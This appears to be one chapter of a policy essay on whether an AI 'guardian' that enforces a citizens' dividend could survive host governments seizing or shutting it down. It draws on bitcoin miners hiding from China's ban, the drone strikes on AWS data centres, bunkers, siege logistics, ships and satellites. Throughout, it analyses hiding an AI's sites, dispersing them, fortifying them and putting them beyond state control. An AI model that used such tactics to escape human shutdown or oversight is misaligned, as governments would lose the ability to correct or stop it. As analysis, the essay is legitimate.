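China's share of Bitcoin's hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*. The Chinese government banned mining in June 2021, and the global hashrate fell 38% that month. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, took this as a sign that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time. The hashrate reached its lowest point, 57 EH/s, on 27 June. By 21 December it was back to 194 EH/s, close to the level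 before the ban, and it set a record in February 2022. These later figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Share of global hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
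| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

(The 2026 column comes from a different tracker, described by Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, so small differences between it and the other columns may not mean much.)

Part of this recovery came from miners who stayed in China and hid. China's reported share of mining was zero in July and August 2021, then 22.3% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that anyone could build so many secret sites in a month. It thought many miners had probably kept running all along and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location. They relied on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. Five years after the ban, China is still the third-largest mining country.

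A small guardian could also try to hide its installations. Each of the 52 needs only two servers, and each pair draws about 29 kilowatts. Hidden sites inside the bound state might survive for years, although somebody would have to smuggle in spare parts.

Moving would be harder for the guardian than it was for the miners. China told the miners to stop but mostly let them keep their machines, which they could ship to any country with cheap power. A state that seized the guardian's servers would keep them. The miners also took almost six months to recover, and in that time a government could send out several rounds of reduced payments. So the guardian's other copies would have to be running before the seizure.

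Some of the new host countries also turned out badly. Power cuts repeatedly stopped Kazakhstan's miners in late 2021, and a week-long internet shutdown stopped them again in January 2022. The government then raised their taxes and cracked down on unregistered sites. In Iran, mining fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes on military and energy sites in February 2026. Iran had less than 1% of the world's hashrate, so the drop hardly affected the network. But because miners go where electricity is cheap, the top three countries again hold about two-thirds of the hashrate.

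Bitcoin kept working throughout because it has no fixed threshold. Any miner still running can add to the record, but taking control requires more than half of the *active* hashrate. (The machines in China in 2019 would have been enough, had the government seized them then instead of banning them later.) A guardian could likewise require a majority of the sites still responding, so it could keep running after losing most of its sites. But hosts could then capture it by seizing fewer sites. If they cut off two of the seven sites and seized three, those three would be a majority of the remaining five. With a fixed threshold of four, the same attack would disable the guardian without capturing it.

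### Ukraine moves its data abroad

Ukraine moved government records abroad when Russia invaded in February 2022. A week before the invasion, parliament had changed a law that required certain state data to stay on servers inside the country. On the day of the invasion, officials met staff from Amazon's cloud business to plan the transfer, and three days later suitcase-sized storage devices had reached Ukraine through Poland. According to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*, the company had moved more than 10 petabytes within about four months, including data from 42 government authorities. Ten petabytes is over 6,000 times the size of Kimi K3's files.

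The country's largest bank, PrivatBank, moved its live systems too. It had 270 applications on 3,500 servers in Ukraine. Amazon says the move took less than 45 days, though an Amazon customer case study says two months. The move is closer than a backup to what a guardian would need, because customers kept using their accounts while the bank ran from abroad.

These are mostly Amazon's own accounts of its work, but it seems clear that software and data can be moved out of a country at war within weeks if the government wants it. Ukraine's parliament changed the law to allow the transfer, and PrivatBank waited for permission from the central bank, according to Amazon Web Services' *PrivatBank Protects Business, Safeguards Customer Access to Banking Services*. A government that wanted to halve its dividend could instead pass a law against moving the register of residents abroad.

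### Running abroad, blocked at home

PrivatBank's customers could reach their money because Ukraine's government and banks cooperated. Without such cooperation, a guardian could keep running abroad and still be unable to pay anyone. Even if all seven foreign sites signed the full monthly payment, the government could tell its banks to reject the transfer or have the central bank refuse to settle it.

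It could even let the money through and tax the dividend at 50%. Residents would then keep $500 each, although the guardian had sent every payment correctly.

Assets abroad would narrow this gap, provided the bound state can't cancel or devalue them. Foreign shares, foreign government bonds and deposits at foreign banks would qualify. The bound state's own bonds would not, even if a foreign trust held them, because the government could refuse to pay. Land and companies at home wouldn't qualify either, because the government could seize them. To pay $50 billion a year forever from investments earning 4% after inflation, the fund would need $1.25 trillion. Norway's oil fund is larger than that, but Norway has fewer than six million people. With a $625 billion fund, taxes would still have to cover $25 billion a year, which the new government wants to save.

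Residents would also need somewhere to receive the money. Some could use accounts at foreign banks, especially those living or travelling abroad. Residents could also use stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to exchange them for dollars, which people can receive on a phone without a local bank. But issuers can freeze tokens, and a government can ban shops and exchanges from accepting them. Many residents would probably still find ways to spend the money, though at a discount and with some risk.

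Foreign assets may be more useful as a penalty. The government that created the dividend could deposit some of the state's own money abroad as a bond, which the guardian would release to residents if a later government cut their payments. In the seizure test, the government gains 2,000 units from an attempt that is sure to succeed and loses 1,100. A bond worth more than 900 units, or $225 billion, would make the attempt a net loss. The guardian could enforce this without reaching anyone's bank account, because it would only need to know that the payments had been cut, and residents could tell it.

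The countries holding the bond could freeze it, as Russia's reserves were frozen, so it should be spread across countries that don't usually act together. It would also be less effective if the bound state could threaten those countries in return. In 2000 the World Bank helped finance a pipeline for Chad's oil under a similar arrangement. Oil companies paid royalties into an account in London, and a Chadian law reserved most of the money for health, schools and other development spending, with a tenth saved for future generations. In December 2005 Chad's parliament abolished the savings fund and freed more money for other uses, including security. The World Bank suspended its loans, and the London account was frozen. Chad's president, Idriss Déby, couldn't reach the money already in London, but he could still reach the oil wells, and he threatened to stop the oil. The two sides compromised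 within months, and the arrangement ended in 2008 when Chad repaid the World Bank early.

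## Can a fortified site hold out?

Copies in several countries protect a guardian only if enough of them survive. Designers could therefore try to make each site harder to shut down, with thick walls, deep tunnels and large stores of fuel. Ordinary data centres have little protection of this kind, as a war in the Gulf showed in 2026.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which fired back at American allies in the region. The next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

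Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones, each with its own power, cooling and network, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two zones at once. Several large banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing app reported disruptions.

Some of the disruption came from the emergency response. At one UAE site, the fire department shut off the mains power and the generators while it fought the fire, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. According to Amazon's status messages, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, firefighting water also damaged some equipment. Backup power wouldn't keep a guardian running if the fire department could order all power shut off.

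Amazon at first expected to reconnect the site within several hours. By the next morning it expected repairs to take at least a day, and at the end of April it expected them to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover anything stored only in one of the UAE zones. The whole Bahrain operation was also effectively offline, with no date given for its return (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Most customers had already restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

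Data centres are easy targets because much of their essential equipment stands outdoors. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that their fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground, and that an air attack can disable a site by destroying its cooling units or generators, even if it hits no servers.

A guardian could also lose its site in a conflict unrelated to the dividend. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately, partly to hurt the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest. It says it is doubtful that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work. A guardian renting space there would have gone offline along with the banks.

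### What the Gulf is changing

The UAE had been planning a single 5-gigawatt AI campus but will now probably spread most of that capacity across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are considering putting some of the data centres underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors and jamming equipment. This account comes from unnamed sources, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease as of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

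Interceptors can only reduce the number of hits. The Emirati military said that Iran had launched more than 540 drones and 165 ballistic missiles at the country by early March. If air defences had stopped 95% of 540 drones, 27 would still have got through.

Secrecy may not last either. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the campus's first site, whose location had not been public. Two sources confirmed to The Straits Times that the site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

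### How much does depth help?

Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain to protect it from air strikes. The tunnels are 80–90 metres deep, according to the BBC's *Damaged or destroyed*. The largest American bunker-buster, the GBU-57, weighs 13.6 tonnes and can reportedly get through about 60 metres of earth, but a shorter distance through hard rock. On 22 June 2025 American bombers dropped 12 of them on Fordow. According to WBHM's *Why America’s giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target*, the bombs seem to have fallen in pairs, with the first cracking the rock so that the second could go deeper. Satellite images in Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* show that the bombers aimed at the plant's two ventilation shafts.

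President Donald Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Within days, somebody leaked an early assessment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, judged that Fordow's entrance had collapsed but its underground infrastructure had survived (Fortune, 2025). The agency had labelled the finding "low confidence", and the White House called it "flat-out wrong". Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that same week that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer operational (Ynetnews' *IAEA chief*).

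Estimates of the setback to Iran's whole nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in the leaked assessment, to decades, according to Trump. A week later a Pentagon spokesman put it at one to two years. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) argues that this uncertainty protects Iran better than granite, because nobody can verify that a strike worked. Iran has still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

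Uncertainty would protect a guardian less than it protects Iran's enriched uranium, which can stay hidden in a tunnel for years without losing its value. A guardian has to keep blocking or sending payments, so a government would know within one payment round whether the guardian had stopped.

The rock may have protected Fordow's underground halls, but the plant still stopped operating. Five months after the strikes, Albright and colleagues found it dormant, with soil filling its entrances, and judged that Iran would have to repair or rebuild the ventilation before using it again. At Natanz, a shallower site, the attacks destroyed both the main electricity supply and the backup generators. Iran later scattered at least 19 chillers around the grounds, probably because they would be hard to replace after another attack. An underground data centre would have the same weak points in its ventilation,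 power supply and cooling.

Weapons also improve after a tunnel is finished, so a guardian meant to last 200 years would have to withstand bombs that nobody has designed yet. The United States and Israel believe that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges to another tunnel complex, at Pickaxe Mountain. The Pentagon has hurried to test munitions that may go deeper than the GBU-57, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026).

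### The CyberBunker raid

A host state can get into a bunker on its own territory without bombs. In 2013 a Dutch businessman, Herman Johan Xennt, bought a former military bunker with five underground floors in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. His company, known as CyberBunker, rented out servers there, and its customers included online drug markets.

German police investigated for almost five years before about 650 officers raided the site on 26 September 2019. The bunker might have survived an air raid, but police arrested several of its operators at a restaurant in the town and seized hundreds of servers from the bunker. In 2021 a court convicted eight people and sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months in prison.

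If robots replaced the staff, police would have nobody to arrest, but they could still dig their way in. Crews tunnelling four metres a day would get through 80 metres of rock in 20 days, unless an armed force stopped them. The delay would give the guardian time to erase its keys and hand its work to sites in other countries.

### Siege

A state could also cut off the bunker's supplies without attacking it. It would cut the power line first, so the guardian would need its own electricity.

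A site that draws 10 megawatts, nearly seven times as much as the small guardian's 104 servers, uses 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours, and a good generator turns roughly 39% of that into electricity, so a site running on diesel generators would burn about 62,000 litres a day, or 1.9 million litres a month. That fuel could arrive in two large tanker lorries a day, which a few police officers could stop on the road.

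| Site | Power, before cooling | Diesel per day | Diesel for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guardian | 1.5 MW | 9,300 litres | 10 million litres |
| Example site | 10 MW | 62,000 litres | 68 million litres |
| 10,000 servers | 145 MW | 900,000 litres | 980 million litres |

The example site could store enough diesel for three years in tanks the size of 27 Olympic swimming pools. But diesel often goes bad within a year or so unless it is treated, and the tanks are a target.

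The site can't be sealed, because nearly all of its electricity turns into heat. If its halls held 50,000 cubic metres of air, ten megawatts would warm that air from 20 °C to the B300's limit of 30 °C in about a minute, assuming the walls and machines absorbed none of the heat. Water stores far more heat, but even 10,000 cubic metres of it would warm by about 20 °C in a day. The site therefore needs pipes or shafts that carry heat to the surface, where an attacker can block or bomb them. The generators would need a constant supply of fresh air and give off another 16 megawatts of heat, and infrared cameras could find a site that hot.

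A nuclear reactor would remove the need for daily fuel deliveries. Westinghouse designed its small eVinci reactor to produce 5 megawatts of electricity for about eight years without refuelling, so two could power the example site. They would release about 20 megawatts of waste heat in addition to the servers' heat, so the site would be no easier to hide or seal. After eight years, the guardian would need new fuel from one of the few companies that make it. American submarine reactors can run for more than 30 years on one load of fuel, but they use weapons-grade uranium, which hardly any government would entrust to an AI. Attackers might be more careful with explosives around a reactor, but Russian troops still seized the Zaporizhzhia plant.

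The guardian would have to hold out for more than 12 years to make seizure a net loss for a government that is sure of success. In the seizure test, such a government gains 2,000 units by halving the dividend and loses 1,100. Each year that the guardian kept the full dividend going before it fell would divide the gain by 1.05, so one year would reduce it only to about 1,905. Against a government that counts only its next four years, holding out for three years would be enough, because only 82 units of gain would be left to set against a loss of 106.

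The guardian probably can't enforce the dividend during the siege, although these sums assume it can. The government can cut the fibre on the first day, and the guardian might then have no way to send instructions to the banks, even if it had fuel for three years. A radio antenna could replace the fibre, but it would have to stand on the surface, where soldiers could jam it or knock it down.

### Chips for 200 years

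Even if no one could cut off its power, cooling or communications, a fortified guardian's servers would wear out. At the lower of IBM's failure rates, 2% a month, the small guardian would need about 25 replacement servers a year if none could be repaired. Over 200 years it would need 5,000, which at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, or 5% of one year's dividend.

The designers could afford to buy enough spare parts for two centuries in advance, but the parts might not work when the guardian needed them. Some capacitors dry out in storage, and flash memory slowly loses its data without power. NVIDIA sold its first DGX server in 2016, so nobody knows whether one would start after 50 years in storage. The guardian would also have to defend its network using old chips, while government hackers would have newer ones.

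Buying new hardware every five years would avoid both problems, but would require 40 purchases over 200 years. If each had a 2% chance of failing because a supplier or its government refused to sell, the guardian would have a 45% chance of completing all 40.

Even a site that could withstand a bombing might close if it couldn't get new chips, and several governments could block the supply. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, which is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips use. The United States also claims authority over exports of many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology.

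Supplier states might also build controls into the chips. In 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

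A location check alone can't stop a chip from working, but it could show a hostile state which mountain the guardian was in. Some AI policy researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews a licence. A supplier state could then disable the guardian by letting the licences lapse, however deep underground it was. NVIDIA said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan.

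### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that the vulnerability of data centres could help keep the peace. In their view, a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI strong enough to dominate everyone else, using anything from spying and covert cyberattacks to attacks on power plants and, at the extreme, missile strikes on the data centres. If every state knows that its rivals can do this, each has a reason to hold back. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear powers during the Cold War.

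Critics reply that states can bury their data centres or spread the work over many sites, which would make sabotage less certain and the threat of it less convincing. The evidence from Iran and the Gulf partly supports both sides. Cheap drones disabled unprotected data centres for months, whereas the United States dropped 12 of its largest bunker-busters on Fordow, Iran's buried enrichment plant, and people still argue about the result. But burying the servers still leaves chillers, air shafts and power lines exposed. Dispersal seems the better defence, because the attacker has to find and hit many targets.

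Interrupting the training of a new AI model can gain a rival valuable time even if the project recovers. A guardian runs a model that already exists, so a foreign attacker gains little from destroying one site if copies elsewhere take over. But a government that wants to halve its dividend may need to stop the guardian only for the few days when the payments go out.

A large guardian could attract foreign attacks even if it threatened no one abroad. From a satellite, 10,000 servers under a mountain would look much like a secret attempt to build a dominant AI. Foreign governments that feared this would have reason to strike before the tunnels were finished, while the machines were still easy to reach. The designers could let inspectors see what the servers were doing, but the inspectors would also learn details useful to an attacker, such as where the air shafts were.

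## Would ships, satellites or the Moon be out of reach?

Even the deepest bunker lies in some state's territory. No state owns the high seas or outer space, so a guardian on a ship or satellite would have no host state in the usual sense. But a lawful ship or satellite is still subject to at least one government, and its owners and staff have to live in some country.

### Choosing a flag

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls the waters up to 12 nautical miles from its shore, and can regulate platforms and similar installations out to 200. Beyond that, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of its *flag state*, the country that registered it, and foreign warships normally may not board it.

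Shipowners can choose which country's flag to sail under. Panama and Liberia register thousands of ships whose owners live elsewhere, and a guardian's designers might find a small country willing to register their ship and promise never to interfere. That promise would keep the country's own officials off the ship, but it wouldn't stop a foreign navy, and the country could give that navy permission to board. Panama and Liberia have both agreed that American officers may board their ships on suspicion of carrying weapons of mass destruction, and if the registry doesn't answer a request within two hours, the Americans may take that as consent. A flag state can also cancel a ship's registration, and any warship may board a ship that has no nationality.

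### The radio ship *Sarah*

Allan Weiner, an American who had run unlicensed radio stations on land, tried to use a foreign flag to avoid US law. He bought an old fishing boat, the *Sarah*, registered it in Honduras and had it towed to an anchorage 4.5 miles off Long Beach, New York, outside what was then the three-mile limit of US territorial waters. The ship broadcast music on four nights in July 1987, until the Coast Guard boarded it on the 28th. Prosecutors deferred the charges after Weiner promised not to resume broadcasting.

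The following year Weiner registered the ship with Sealand, the platform that later hosted HavenCo, in exchange for free advertising. Neither Britain nor the United States recognised the registration, according to *In re Application of Weiner Broadcasting Company* (1992), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio stations and satellites in the United States. In August 1988 Weiner again promised not to broadcast. On 4 October he sold the ship to an English company, with an option to buy it back, and the station returned to the air. On 17 October a federal judge ordered it to stop, and the Coast Guard delivered the order to the ship.

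The order soon became permanent. In *United States v. Weiner* (1988), Judge McNaught of the District Court for Massachusetts noted that international radio regulations forbid broadcasting stations on ships outside national territory. He treated the *Sarah* as an American vessel because Weiner's group had registered it in Maine after the government sued, so the case is a poor test of Sealand's flag. But he also held that American radio law covers any transmission received in the United States, wherever it starts, and this reasoning would apply to a ship under any flag.

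Bender (1988), in *The Case of The SARAH*, argued that existing law did not authorise the seizure of a foreign-registered ship. That argument was little help to Weiner, because the court could forbid him and his colleagues to broadcast. A guardian's payment orders wouldn't be public broadcasts, but the bound state could pass a similar law against receiving or obeying them, and could arrest any of the guardian's staff who came within its reach.

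### The state of registry

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 follows the same pattern as the law of the sea. Article II bars states from claiming territory in space. Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do there and requires states to give them "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, the state that registered a space object, its *state of registry*, keeps jurisdiction and control over it. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) explains that registration therefore determines the first layer of rules on matters such as licensing, cybersecurity and sanctions.

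If a small country registered the guardian's satellites and promised to leave them alone, its courts and regulators would have the main legal authority over them, rather than those of the United States or the bound state. But registering a satellite is less flexible than registering a ship, because only a *launching state* may do it, meaning a state that launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If the rocket takes off from Florida, the United States is also a launching state and shares liability for any damage, so it has a reason to demand some control. The promise would also conflict with the Outer Space Treaty's Article VI, which requires continuing supervision, because the country can't supervise a guardian it has agreed not to interfere with.

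Some lawyers expect orbit to weaken states much more than this. In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma argues that regulators cannot board an orbital server, and that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected". He is right about boarding, at least for now, but a state can order the operator to send the satellite a command, much as one letter took Fable 5 offline without anyone touching a server. International radio regulations require satellites to be able to stop transmitting immediately on command.

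Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, argues instead for clearer rules in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026). He would treat a satellite licensed in the United States as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data enters or leaves. This would stop countries under the satellite's path from claiming authority over it, but it would confirm the power of the state of registry and leave the bound state in charge of ground stations on its territory.

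### How much computing is in orbit?

Very little computing is in orbit so far, although companies have plans for enormous amounts.

| Project | In orbit | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud (US) | One satellite with one NVIDIA H100 GPU, launched November 2025 | Up to 88,000 satellites |
| Axiom Space (US) | Two small computing nodes, launched January 2026 | A larger network |
| ADA Space (China) | 12 satellites, launched May 2025 | 2,800 satellites |
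| Google's Project Suncatcher (US) | None | Two prototypes by early 2027, then clusters of satellites |
| SpaceX's Starmind (US) | None | Up to 1 million satellites |

Starcloud trained a small language model on its satellite in late 2025. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) calls this the first training of its kind in space. The satellite has one GPU, which uses up to 0.7 kilowatts and has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 such satellites just to hold Kimi K3's weights. The small guardian needs 832 newer GPUs and about 1.5 megawatts. ADA Space's 12 satellites can reportedly do about 5 million billion operations a second in total, less than a tenth of what one DGX B300 server can.

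SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for permission to launch its million satellites (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC approved the plan with conditions on 25 November, but had not yet approved the debris arrangements for satellites above 600 kilometres. SpaceX must start launching by 2033, have 100,000 satellites up by 2035 and finish by 2040 (The Rundown AI, *FCC clears up to 1 million SpaceX AI satellites amid crowding concerns*, 2026). Each satellite would be 70–75 metres long (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

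SpaceX hopes to begin in 2028. On 1 December NVIDIA announced a version of its newest AI hardware that it redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). According to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026), this version is called Kyber Galaxy and will go into the Starmind satellites. Google has booked one of Blue Origin's large rockets for Suncatcher (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

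Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites. An FCC notice (2026) lists an application from Orbital Compute for 100,000, and another (2026) lists one from Cowboy Space for 20,000. With Starcloud's and SpaceX's applications, the total is about 1.26 million, compared with fewer than 18,000 satellites of any kind in orbit today. Most of the proposed satellites will probably never fly, but even one successful project would have room for the small guardian.

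Cooling is harder than the cold of space suggests, because a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. A panel at 27 °C that radiates from both sides sheds about 0.8 kilowatts per square metre of panel, if it absorbs no heat from the Sun or the Earth. The small guardian would need about 1,800 square metres of these panels, the area of seven tennis courts, plus about 3,700 square metres of solar panels. Designers could divide the panels among many satellites.

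Cost would not rule out running the guardian in orbit. LaRivee and Petit estimate that orbital data centres cost seven to ten times as much as those on the ground. At ten times the price, the small guardian's servers would cost $520 million, or about 1% of one year's dividend.

Orbit would also make capture harder. The TEE.fail attack on encrypted memory requires someone to attach a device to the server, and a host state's technicians can't do that to a satellite. For this reason, the startup Cryptosat launched a satellite the size of a coffee mug in 2022 to hold cryptographic keys. A guardian on the ground could keep one share of its key on a satellite like this, which would cost far less than moving all its servers into orbit.

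But moving to orbit leaves fewer governments to choose from, because nearly all the orbital projects are American or Chinese. A guardian on an American company's satellites would again depend on the US government.

### Floating and undersea data centres

The sea is a much easier place to run computers, since cold water can take away the heat. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel container with 855 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. When it raised the container two years later, six of the servers had failed, compared with eight of 135 similar servers on land. Microsoft thought the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping into the equipment had helped. A lower failure rate would help a guardian that nobody could easily repair, although the test used ordinary servers, not the hotter machines that run AI. Microsoft has since stopped building undersea data centres.

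Chinese companies have gone further. The first stage of a project off Shanghai has 2.3 megawatts, more than the small guardian needs, and the full site is supposed to reach 24. The American company Nautilus put a data centre of about 7 megawatts on a barge in the port of Stockton, California, and the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines has planned one of up to 73 megawatts on a converted ship.

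All of these are in a state's own waters or would dock at a port, where they can get power and fibre. A ship that left those waters would lose both. The small guardian's generators would burn about 3.4 million litres of diesel a year, which a small tanker could carry, but the ship would also need spare parts, and whoever supplied them would need a port. It would have to communicate by satellite, probably through a company that some government could order to cut it off. An undersea site would depend on a cable that a ship could cut by dragging its anchor. Investigators suspected this had happened when two data cables in the Baltic Sea broke within two days in November 2024.

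### What a satellite needs from the ground

States would have their earliest chance to stop an orbital guardian at launch. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to launch 36 internet satellites for OneWeb unless the British government sold its stake in the company. OneWeb left the satellites at the launch site in Kazakhstan and finished its network with American and Indian rockets. A guardian's designers could also look for another launch provider, but they might lose everything they had shipped to the first.

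Someone would have to keep launching satellites for as long as the guardian ran. Satellites in low orbit typically last about five years, and nobody repairs their servers. If 2% of the servers failed each month, which is the lower of IBM's figures, only 30% would still work after five years, so the designers would have to launch about 350 to have 104 left. The guardian would need 40 generations of satellites over 200 years. With a 2% risk of failing to buy the chips for each generation, it would have a 45% chance of completing all 40. Adding a 2% risk each time that no one would launch the satellites would reduce that chance to 20%.

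The satellites also need radio frequencies. States share these out through the ITU, the UN agency that sets the radio regulations, and then license their own operators. Lupi and de Sá e Frade point out that a company can satisfy all the proposed European rules on space and still need separate radio licences. Iran used this system against Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which worked there without permission. In 2024 an ITU board sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for Starlink's frequencies, to have the service cut off there. Many smuggled terminals kept working, so a ruling of this kind may not cut off a guardian whose operator has the backing of a powerful government, though it would be a greater threat to one without such backing.

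Ground stations are another weak point. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one station in about ten minutes, so it needs many stations or laser links to other satellites to stay in contact. On the morning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the KA-SAT communications satellite, including many outside Ukraine, without harming the satellite. The bound state could likewise seize or hack the stations that receive the guardian's orders.

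The host state couldn't easily stop the guardian from sending a message to another country, though. If the designers had put a bond abroad as a penalty for cutting the dividend, the guardian could send the release order directly to a small dish on the trustee's roof.

The company that owns the satellites can stop them too. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* describes how commercial operators, under pressure from the US government, stopped selling images of the region around the war with Iran. Gulf investors reportedly bought more than a fifth of the shares in SpaceX's stock market flotation, but LaRivee and Petit note that investment alone doesn't give them explicit control over the satellites. Even if the guardian had no human staff, its state of registry would still need somebody to hold the licence and answer for any collision.

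### Attacks in orbit

Anyone with the right equipment can predict where a satellite will be, and amateurs track even some secret ones. A satellite that dodges a missile uses fuel it can't replace. Satellites also have to avoid each other. Starlink satellites made 145,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months before July 2025, according to The Space Review. A guardian's satellites would need tracking data to do the same, and much of that data comes from the American military.

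A government that wants only to stop the dividend would probably start with jamming, which drowns out the satellite's signals with stronger ones. Jamming is cheap and leaves no debris, and the government can stop it at any time. It works best near the jammer, so the guardian could still reach other countries, but the bound state mainly needs to block signals at home.

The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, but none has shot down another country's. One reason is the debris. China's 2007 test left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, at an altitude where many will stay in orbit for decades. Russia's 2021 test left more than 1,500, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. A state that shot down a satellite running the guardian would endanger its own satellites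 as well as everyone else's.

The bound state in the dividend example probably has no such missile, so putting the guardian in orbit would protect it fairly well from that state's army. A larger power could attack without making debris. In 1984 astronauts on the American space shuttle caught two stranded communications satellites and brought them back to Earth, with the insurers' agreement. In 2022 a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead Chinese satellite to a higher orbit. The same methods could move a guardian's satellite or turn its antennas away from Earth.

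Spreading the guardian over hundreds of satellites would defeat most of these attacks, because destroying a few would not stop the rest. But the guardian might not survive a nuclear explosion in space. In 1962 the American test Starfish Prime disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

### The Moon and Mars

Distance would make a guardian harder to attack, but also harder to supply.

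| | Low orbit | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay, one way | A few thousandths of a second | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Journey from Earth | Minutes to hours | Three days to several months | Six to ten months, with a launch window every 26 months |
| States able to reach it | About ten, with their own rockets | Five have landed a craft intact | Two have operated a craft on the surface for more than a few minutes |

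The delay hardly matters for a monthly dividend. Even on Mars, the guardian could answer a bank's question within 45 minutes. But the delay would matter for defending the guardian's accounts against hackers, who could do a lot of damage in that time. A guardian on Mars would also lose contact with Earth for about two weeks every 26 months, when the Sun comes between the two planets, and a dead man's switch would have to allow for that.

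Power is a bigger problem on the Moon. Night lasts about 14 days at most places on the surface. The small guardian would need about 500 megawatt-hours to run through it, and the batteries to store that much energy would weigh around 2,000 tonnes. Some peaks near the poles are in sunlight most of the time, but they are few, so several states may want the same ones. A nuclear reactor would not need sunlight. NASA wants a 100-kilowatt reactor ready to launch to the Moon by 2030, but the guardian would need 15 of that size.

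So far, lunar data centres consist of a few small tests. In February 2025 the American company Lonestar sent an 8-terabyte storage device to the Moon on a commercial lander. The device worked on the way there, but the lander tipped over, and its mission ended within a day. Eight terabytes would hold five copies of Kimi K3's files, so a similar device could already store a guardian's weights on the Moon if it landed safely, but running them there is much further off.

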